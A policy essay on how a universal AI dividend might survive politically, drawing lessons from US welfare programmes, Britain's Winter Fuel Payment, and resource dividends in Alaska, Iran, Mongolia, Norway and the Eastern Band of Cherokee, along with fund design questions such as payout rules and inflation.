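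Cash welfare fits the paradox best. In 1996 Congress replaced an open-ended right to assistance with fixed grants to the states, which do not rise with inflation or in a recession. Adjusted for inflation, spending on cash assistance fell by 78% between 1993 and 2016. By 2022, 18 states paid a family of three less than a fifth of the poverty line.

Medicaid began as a health programme for people on cash welfare, so it might have shrunk as well. Instead, Congress extended it to children and pregnant women with higher incomes in the 1980s, and later to other adults. Rising medical prices can increase spending without any increase in political support, but they probably don't explain all of Medicaid's growth. Its spending grew by 4.9% a year after inflation and population growth, compared with 4.1% for Medicare, which faces the same medical prices.

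Greenstein's figures end in 2019, and his conclusion looks weaker now. A targeted programme can grow for 40 years and still be easier to cut than a universal one. The budget law of July 2025 cut projected federal spending over ten years by about $900 billion on Medicaid and nearly $190 billion on SNAP, according to the Congressional Budget Office. It did not change Social Security pensions, partly because Senate rules bar such changes in that kind of bill. During a government shutdown in November 2025, SNAP payments stopped or came late for millions of people, while pensions arrived as usual.

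### What else protects a programme

Greenstein attributes much of the difference between programmes to whether recipients work or have worked. The tax credit goes only to people with earnings, and Social Security pensioners have paid into the system. Cash welfare and unemployment insurance, the clearest losers in the table, mostly go to people without jobs who many voters think could work.

Survey wording shows how much the image of recipients matters. In 2014, 62% of Americans said the country spent too little on helping the poor, but only 19% said it spent too little on "welfare". Support for the child tax credit falls by 14 to 18 percentage points when pollsters describe it as cash for families instead of a tax credit. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that white Americans' stereotypes of black people explained much of their hostility to welfare.

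Benefits other than cash can gain defenders besides the people who receive them. Hospitals lobby for Medicaid, and food retailers lobby for SNAP. Urban members of Congress have voted for farm subsidies partly because the same bills renew SNAP. An AI dividend paid in cash would have no comparable industry behind it, though AI companies might defend it if it made the public more accepting of their products.

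Who funds a programme matters because American states have to balance their budgets and can save money by cutting benefits. Between 2000 and 2017, funding for 13 large federal grants that gave states or cities wide discretion fell by 37% after adjusting for inflation and population growth. The federal government has paid for SNAP benefits and the tax credit, so states could not save money by cutting them. The 2025 law weakens that protection for SNAP by making many states pay for part of the benefits.

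Programmes are also more likely to last if payments continue without a new vote. Spending on American programmes funded by standing law rose by 154% per person after inflation between 1979 and 2019. Spending on programmes that need an annual vote, apart from defence and veterans' health care, grew by less than 2% in total. The dividend in the Sanders bill would start out less secure because it would need a further law before anyone got a cheque. A law that paid every resident automatically would probably do more to keep the dividend alive than a debate over whether to exclude the rich.

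Greenstein also notes that targeted programmes are cheaper to expand. In November 2021 the House of Representatives passed a bill that widened Medicaid and health insurance subsidies but left out dental and vision care for everyone on Medicare, mainly because of the cost. The targeted programmes that have grown most reach well beyond the poor. In 2020, half of the states set the income limit for children's public health insurance at or above 255% of the poverty line, which was about $55,000 for a family of three. Two-thirds of Americans said that they, a relative or a friend had used Medicaid. A programme can therefore give voters a personal stake, if they need one, without paying everybody.

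### Two broad payments that governments withdrew

The expanded US child tax credit reached nearly every family with children but lasted only a year. In 2021 Congress raised the credit from $2,000 a child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six. For the first time, families with no earnings could get the full amount. Monthly payments covered about 60 million children from July to December.

The House voted to continue the expansion, but the Senate was evenly split, and Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, refused to support the bill. He objected to its cost and wanted a work requirement. The share of children in poverty, counting taxes and benefits, rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022, though the end of the pandemic relief payments also contributed.

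Millions of middle-income parents lost $1,000 or more per child, but the backlash was too weak to restore the money. Six months of payments may have been too short for families to come to rely on them. The smaller credit survived and is now worth up to $2,200, but it still grows with earnings, so the poorest families get little or nothing. Voters kept the part that rewarded work, as Greenstein's analysis would suggest.

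Britain's Winter Fuel Payment had gone to nearly all pensioners for more than 20 years when the new Labour government restricted it in July 2024. About ten million people lost up to £300 each. In May 2025 Labour did badly in local elections and lost a parliamentary seat by six votes, and many Labour politicians blamed the cut. The government changed course within weeks. If the payment had only ever gone to pensioners on means-tested benefits, ending it would probably have caused much less trouble.

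However, the case does not show that universality alone brought the payment back. Greenstein finds that Americans are more willing to support old people than almost any other group, and British pensioners also vote at high rates. Ministers still recover the restored payment from better-off pensioners, and that drew far less protest. Voters had also quietly let inflation remove almost half the value of the basic amount, which has been £200 since 2000. A universal dividend could lose value the same way unless the law raised it with prices.

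### When most voters have no wages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from countries where most adults work or have retired on what they earned. Moene and Wallerstein assume that more than half of the population is employed. If AI took most jobs, the voter who decides elections would no longer be a worker who supports benefits as insurance against bad luck.

Before that point, fear of losing work could make targeted payments more popular. If the middle voter's risk in the three-person example doubles to 20%, she votes for a 20% tax, and the targeted payment rises from $8,700 to about $15,300. But Moene and Wallerstein show that if her pay also falls relative to the average, she can afford less insurance and may want lower benefits for people without work. Across 18 rich countries from 1980 to 1995, they found less spending on insurance against lost income where pay was more unequal. AI could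 increase both the risk of losing work and the inequality of pay, so its effect on her vote is uncertain.

Suppose the middle voter loses her job permanently, so that only the rich voter has any income. Each percentage point of tax on his $60,000 gives the other two $300 each if they split it, or $200 each if he also gets a payment. They are a majority and would do better by excluding him. Paying everyone would no longer be necessary to win the middle voter's support, because she would already qualify for a targeted payment.

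The programme's survival would then depend on whether that majority could make the owners of AI pay. Owners could move their companies abroad, spend heavily on elections or lobby against the tax. *Democracy, Class Interests and Redistribution*, a study of rich democracies, argues that poor people have been able to keep up with the middle class mainly because the middle class wanted insurance and public services for itself. It warns that the poor depend on the middle class seeing their interests as shared. If most people had no wages, the middle class would also depend on others, and could bargain only with its votes.

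Attitudes to people without jobs might soften if work were plainly unavailable. During the pandemic, Congress greatly increased unemployment benefits with federal money, then let the increase expire in 2021 as jobs returned. Mass unemployment caused by AI might not end with jobs returning. But it would probably arrive unevenly, and nurses and electricians who still had plenty of work might tell laid-off clerks to retrain.

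People who had never earned a wage would also lack one of Social Security's main protections, the claim that recipients paid for their benefits. They would need another claim, such as ownership. Resource-wealth payments in Alaska, Iran and Mongolia are a closer guide to how well that works than American welfare is.

A global fund would have no voters to defend it. Recipients in Malawi could not vote out an American government that stopped contributing, whether the fund paid everyone there or only the poorest. In 2025 the United States closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, and cancelled most of its programmes, and the people abroad who lost help had no vote. The fund's money would be safer if it owned shares outright, or held contracts that companies could not cancel, than if it relied on a new contribution each year.

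## What happened to dividends paid from oil and other public windfalls

Alaska has sent its residents a share of its oil wealth every year since 1982, whether or not they work. Iran and Mongolia have made similar payments to almost everyone. Norway has a far larger oil fund but has never paid a dividend from it. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, divides half of its casino profits among its members.

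| | Source of the money | Recipients | Legal protection | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Returns on saved oil royalties | Most residents, including children | A formula in state law that legislators may ignore | Paid every year, but in 2026 at under a third of the formula amount |
| Iran | Higher fuel and bread prices | Nearly everyone, later all but the richest tenth | An ordinary law with no inflation adjustment | Lost over nine-tenths of its value by 2022 |
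| Mongolia | Mining revenue and loans against it | Every citizen from 2010 to 2012, otherwise children | Ordinary laws | Stopped, restarted, narrowed and widened again |
| Norway | Returns on saved oil revenue | Nobody directly, since the money goes to the state budget | A spending limit that the parties agreed on | Fund worth about $2 trillion in 2025 |
| Eastern Band | Casino profits | Enrolled members | Tribal law and a federally approved plan | Paid since the 1990s |

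### How Alaska came to pay everyone the same

In 1976, shortly before oil began to flow from Prudhoe Bay, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but may not spend it. The Alaska Supreme Court wrote in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that the amendment was meant to save for the future and to keep politicians from wasting the coming oil money. Governor Jay Hammond, who proposed it, argued that revenue from non-renewable resources belonged to future Alaskans as well as living ones.

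Alaska originally planned to pay larger dividends to longer-term residents. A 1980 law would have given each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, or about $1,050 for someone who had lived there throughout and $50 for a newcomer. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in 1982. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*, the legislature responded by authorising the same payment for everyone who had lived in the state for six months. The residence requirement is now a full calendar year.

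The formula in state law has three steps:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and take 21% of the total.
2. Set aside half of that for dividends.
3. Divide the money by the number of eligible people.

Net income here means interest, rents, company dividends and gains on investments that the managers have sold. If it totals $22.5 billion over five years, 21% is about $4.7 billion, half of that is about $2.4 billion, and each of some 620,000 recipients gets about $3,800. Those are roughly the numbers for 2026, but Alaskans received $1,200 that year.

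| Year | Dividend | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First payment |
| 1984 | $331 | Lowest in cash terms |
| 2000 | $1,964 | End of a long rise in share prices |
| 2008 | $2,069 | Last payment before the financial crisis reached the average |
| 2012 | $878 | Crisis losses still in the five-year average |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last year the state followed the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
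| 2020 | $992 | Pandemic year |
| 2022 | $3,284 | High oil prices, includes energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Lowest after inflation |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 of energy relief |

The amounts up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, which also shows how universal the dividend is. In 2024 the state paid 624,489 people out of a population of 741,147, or 84%. Newcomers and people with certain criminal convictions don't qualify, and some residents don't apply.

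### The 2016 veto and the bargaining since

By 2016 oil prices had collapsed and Alaska had a deficit of several billion dollars. Legislators voted the usual sum for dividends, an estimated $1.362 billion, but Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut it to about $696 million, so each recipient got roughly half the expected amount. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, without a governor being able to veto the money.

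In 2017 Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the dividend needs a new vote by the legislature every year and is subject to the governor's veto. The state constitution bans setting revenue aside for particular purposes, because its framers wanted politicians to weigh every use of public money each year. The court read the 1976 amendment that created the Permanent Fund as an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out. The constitution therefore protects the fund's capital but doesn't guarantee the dividend.

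Competition for the money then became much sharper under a 2018 law, when the state began to draw up to 5% of the fund's average value each year for public services as well as dividends. The draw now supplies more than half of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund*, and legislators who want a larger dividend have to take the money from schools, savings or something else. Alaska has no personal income tax or state sales tax to make up the difference. Dividends took about 38% of the draw in 2018 and about 17% in 2026, when the $1,000 dividend cost $674 million.

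Alaska's politicians renegotiate the dividend every year. In 2021, a motion to pay $1,100 missed the three-quarters majority needed to use a state savings account, which left $525 in the budget (Alaska Public Media, *Senate passes budget, motion funding $1,100 PFD fails*, 2021). Legislators later settled on $1,114. In 2025, Governor Mike Dunleavy asked for about $3,900, which would have used more than half of the state's main rainy-day fund (Stone, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025).

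The 2026 round is the most telling because the state had the money for a larger dividend. War in Iran had pushed the price of Alaskan oil from an average of $67 a barrel to well over $100. Dunleavy again asked for the formula amount, about $3,800, which would have cost $2.365 billion. The House voted for $1,500 and the Senate for $1,000 plus a $150 energy rebate. They compromised on $1,000 plus a $200 rebate, in a budget that passed the House by 21 votes to 19. Most of the extra oil revenue went to schools, infrastructure and other programmes. Will Stapp, a Republican who opposed the budget, complained that the state was "absolutely swimming in money", according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*.

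This is some evidence against the theory that paying everyone makes a program politically safe. Universality seems to have protected the dividend from abolition much better than from cuts. Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, and the legislature never paid one during his eight years in office. But no legislature has been willing to pay nothing. Walker, running for governor again in 2026, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 per person (Stone 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*), and he lost.

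### Poverty and work in Alaska

In 2016 the University of Alaska economists Gunnar Knapp, Matthew Berman and Mouhcine Guettabi estimated that a $1,000 cut in the dividend would push 12,000 to 15,000 people below the poverty line, up to 2% of the state's population. Walker's veto cut the dividend by about that much. A flat cut also takes a larger share of income from poor families. A family of four loses $4,000, which is 10% of a $40,000 income but 2% of a $200,000 income.

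Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested whether Alaska's dividend makes people work less. They compared Alaska with a mix of other states, none of which paid a dividend, weighted to resemble Alaska before 1982. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect. They found no effect on employment and a rise in part-time work of 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

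Some people probably cut their hours. Jones and Marinescu think dividend spending created enough local jobs to offset this, and employment did better in businesses that sell locally than in those that sell outside the state. But the money came from a fund, without any tax increase to discourage work, and it added only a few per cent to a typical income. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an AI dividend large enough to live on would affect employment.

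### Iran's monthly payment

Iran began a much bigger program in December 2010. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government sharply raised the prices of petrol, electricity and bread, which it had long kept far below cost. Cheap petrol mostly benefits people with cars, so the government returned part of the money in equal payments of 455,000 rials a month per person, then worth about $45. More than 70 million people, over nine-tenths of the population, received the payments, which came to more than a quarter of a median household's income. Poverty fell at first. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei later found no sign that recipients had worked less overall.

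Iran's cash payments were badly financed from the start. The law allotted about half of the revenue from higher prices to households, but the payments cost more than the entire revenue, and the government covered part of the gap by borrowing from the central bank. That borrowing added to inflation, as did international sanctions. The monthly payment stayed at 455,000 rials for more than a decade while prices rose over tenfold. By the spring of 2022 it was worth about $1.50 at the market exchange rate.

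Iran's governments kept trying to exclude richer households from the payments. Officials first planned to sort families into income groups using forms the families filled in themselves, but gave up when people disputed the results. In 2014 President Hassan Rouhani asked the well-off to give up the payments. About 73 million people signed up again, and only 2.4 million declined. Parliament voted in 2016 to cut off 24 million people, but the government removed just a few million.

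The richest tenth finally lost the payment in 2022, when the government ended a subsidy on imported food and gave everyone else 3 to 4 million rials a month, between six and nine times the old sum. A government can apparently exclude people from a universal payment more easily once inflation has made it hardly worth defending, and when most voters gain from the change.

### Mongolia's election promises

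Mongolia's Child Money Programme began in 2005 with a proxy means test that selected poor families with at least three children. A year later, with copper and gold prices rising and a new windfall tax on mining, the government extended the payments to every child. In the 2008 election, one main party promised each citizen 1 million tugrik and the other promised 1.5 million (about $1,300). The coalition formed after the election set up a Human Development Fund for mining revenue, scrapped the child payments and in 2010 began paying all citizens instead. By 2011 each person was getting 21,000 tugrik a month, about $17.

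Mongolia's mining revenue could not cover the payments, so the state borrowed against future sales of coal and copper. The payments ended after the 2012 election, and the new government went back to paying a benefit for children, at 20,000 tugrik a month per child. When commodity prices slumped, Mongolia needed a rescue led by the International Monetary Fund and restricted the benefit to the poorest 60% of children. It soon widened the programme to 80%, then to nearly every child. In 2020, during the pandemic, it raised the payment fivefold. In about 15 years, the programme had gone from targeted to universal, ended, returned as universal, and been targeted again for a time.

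Mongolia also gave each citizen 1,072 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state coal company, before a planned stock market listing. The government kept postponing the listing, and most people could not sell their shares. Around ten years later, in 2021, the company paid each holder a dividend of 96,480 tugrik, about $34.

### The $5,000 Trump dividend

Mongolia's parties paid part of what they had offered, but President Trump's offer of a dividend had no fund behind it. On 9 September 2026 he told a Republican convention in Dallas, "If the Republicans win, you win with us and you get $5,000." The payment, which he called the Trump Dividend, depended on his party keeping both houses of Congress in November and would have needed a new law. Trump pointed to $21 trillion of investment in the United States, but that money did not belong to the government.

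Trump kept changing who would receive the $5,000 dividend. On 2 October he wrote that every US citizen would, and told a crowd in Alabama the same day that adult citizens would. On 3 October he wrote "all Adult Citizens". *Trump keeps changing who gets his $5,000 dividend* (Hong, 2026) estimates the difference between the two versions at 73 million people and $400 billion, though its population figures seem to include non-citizens. *Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress* (Gioino, 2026) estimates that the adult version would have cost about $1.22 trillion. That is three and a half times the yearly payout that Senator Sanders's office expects from his fund.

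In a September poll by The Economist and YouGov, 21% of registered voters thought Trump would definitely or probably pay the promised dividend if Republicans won, and 57% thought he would not. Only 45% of Republicans expected the money. Trump had already floated a $5,000 dividend from government savings and $2,000 cheques from tariff revenue, and neither had arrived. The poll doesn't show whether voters doubted Trump or dividends in general, but they were also split on whether the payments were a good idea, with 43% for and 45% against.

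The promise depended on the election result and lapsed when Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend 45 times in a row, though they argue about the size of the next one. An AI dividend would probably earn more trust if it started small and was paid every year than if it depended on an election result.

### Norway and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians

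Norway pays no personal dividends from its oil, so politicians can't compete for votes by promising larger ones. The state has put its oil income into a fund since 1996 and invests it entirely abroad. Since 2017 it has aimed to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year, the expected return after inflation, down from 4% previously. With the fund at about $2 trillion, 3% is $60 billion, or nearly $11,000 for each of 5.6 million Norwegians, who receive it through hospitals, pensions and lower taxes.

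Norway's spending rule is an agreement among the main parties. Governments have exceeded it in crises such as the pandemic, but it has held up well over time. Norwegians already had a broad welfare state that most of them trusted, so spending the money through the budget was a small step. In a country with poor services or an untrustworthy treasury, the same arrangement could leave citizens with neither cash payments nor decent public services.

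The Eastern Band, by contrast, wrote the split into law. It opened a large casino in 1997, and tribal law gives half of the profits to members in equal payments twice a year and the other half to the tribal government. Federal law allows such payments only under a plan that the Interior Department has approved. The tribal council could change the split, but it would have to do so openly and get the department's approval again, which is more than Alaska's legislature has to do.

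The payment is universal only among members, who must have an ancestor on a 1924 tribal roll and at least one-sixteenth Eastern Cherokee ancestry. Their neighbours in the same counties get nothing, so the economist Randall Akee and colleagues could compare children in both groups, including Cherokee children who were different ages when the payments began. They reported in 2010 that an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21 in the poorest households, and that parents did not work less.

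The casino is a single business, however, and a tribe can't diversify quickly. The casino closed for about two months in 2020, and competitors have since opened within driving distance.

### When revenue falls

Paying everyone a fixed sum costs as much in a bad year as in a good one. Iran and Mongolia both promised such payments and borrowed when the money ran short. Since 2018, Alaska's rule has avoided this problem by setting the annual withdrawal from its fund at 5% of the fund's average value over the first five of the last six fiscal years. Between 2019 and 2026 the withdrawal never changed by more than 10% in a year, although the fund grew by a quarter in the year to June 2021.

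For AI shares, averaging would do little more than slow a fall in payments. Suppose the Sanders fund is worth $7 trillion for several years, then loses half its value and doesn't recover. Without averaging, the payment per resident falls at once from about $1,030 to $515. With a five-year average, it falls by about $100 a year for five years, but in the first year the fund pays out 9% of its reduced value. If share prices stayed low, this would reduce the fund's capital.

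Alaska's experience also shows the risk of counting only cash income. Its legislature can spend only from an earnings account, which grows when managers sell investments at a profit. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Trustees Paper 9* (2021) warned that several years with few such sales could leave the account short even if the fund's market value was healthy. Roll Call reported that the Sanders fund could never sell its AI shares, so it would be in that position every year.

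Letting the fund sell shares would cover the payments but shrink its stake in the companies. If the shares yield 0.5% in cash and the fund has to pay out 5%, it must sell 4.5% of its holding every year, and after ten years a 50% stake in each company would be down to about 32%. Sanders wants the public to have a say in how the companies behave as well as a share of the money, and selling shares to pay out the money would reduce that say.

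Diversification is the other standard protection. Alaska law requires it, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation has told legislators that even the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, is too concentrated in technology to hold alone. By that standard a fund of AI companies is reckless. One reason to accept some of that risk is that AI shares, like the warrants in Bores's plan, could gain value just when people are losing work. A fund that swapped all of them for bonds and property would be steadier but lose that insurance. Owning shares in firms that use AI as well as firms that sell it, as OpenAI proposed, is a reasonable compromise.

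### Competing claims on the budget

Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund, which has lasted and reached $89.3 billion in April 2026. The dividend has no comparable protection, so legislators have turned to cutting it to balance the budget. The governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants to amend the constitutional rules for the fund and says he would consider protecting the dividend as part of a wider deal.

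One version would reserve half of each year's draw for dividends, or about $3,200 per recipient on a $4 billion draw. Keithley (2026), in *The fiscal amendment*, supports this although it would pay about 29% less than the existing formula on average from 2028 to 2036. He has long advocated the dividend, so his support for a smaller one shows how little he thinks the formula is worth without legal force. The objection is that a fixed share would force deeper cuts to schools when oil revenue fell. Keithley would presumably answer that legislators could tax the rich instead of cutting every child's dividend by $1,000.

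A federal AI fund would start with weaker protection than Alaska's, because a later Congress could repeal an ordinary law and a constitutional amendment needs the approval of 38 states. Congress could instead give people the shares themselves, as Mongolia did. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property, though it could still tax the dividends heavily. If people can sell their shares, ownership may become concentrated, as it soon did in Russia after many citizens cheaply sold the privatisation vouchers they were given in 1992. Congress could prevent that by letting people collect dividends but not sell, though a family in trouble then couldn't sell its shares to raise money.

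### Inflation

Iran's payment lost its value because the law fixed it in rials, and each government could save money by not raising it. Alaska's dividend isn't adjusted for inflation either. Matching the first payment of $1,000 in 1982 would have taken about $3,300 in 2025, but Alaska paid $1,000, the lowest amount on record after adjusting for inflation, according to *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026).

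The state has taken better care of the fund. It has moved $27.6 billion of earnings into the principal to offset inflation, though legislators have to vote for each transfer. Norway's method doesn't require transfers, because the government spends only the return after inflation and leaves the rest in the fund.

A payout set as a percentage of an AI fund's value would also tend to rise with prices over the long run, because companies can charge more when other prices rise. But it would not reliably keep up with inflation from year to year. American shares lost much of their real value during the high inflation of the 1970s.

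Some university endowments raise their spending with inflation each year but keep it within a set percentage range of the endowment's value. An AI fund could do the same, raising last year's payment in line with prices as long as the result stayed between 4% and 6% of the fund's value per person. With $7 trillion and 340 million residents, that range would be about $820 to $1,240, so a $1,000 payment would rise to $1,030 after a year of 3% inflation. If the fund lost half its value, the upper limit would cut the payment to about $620. People would face a sharp drop in a crash, but in ordinary years the dividend would keep up with prices without any action by Congress.
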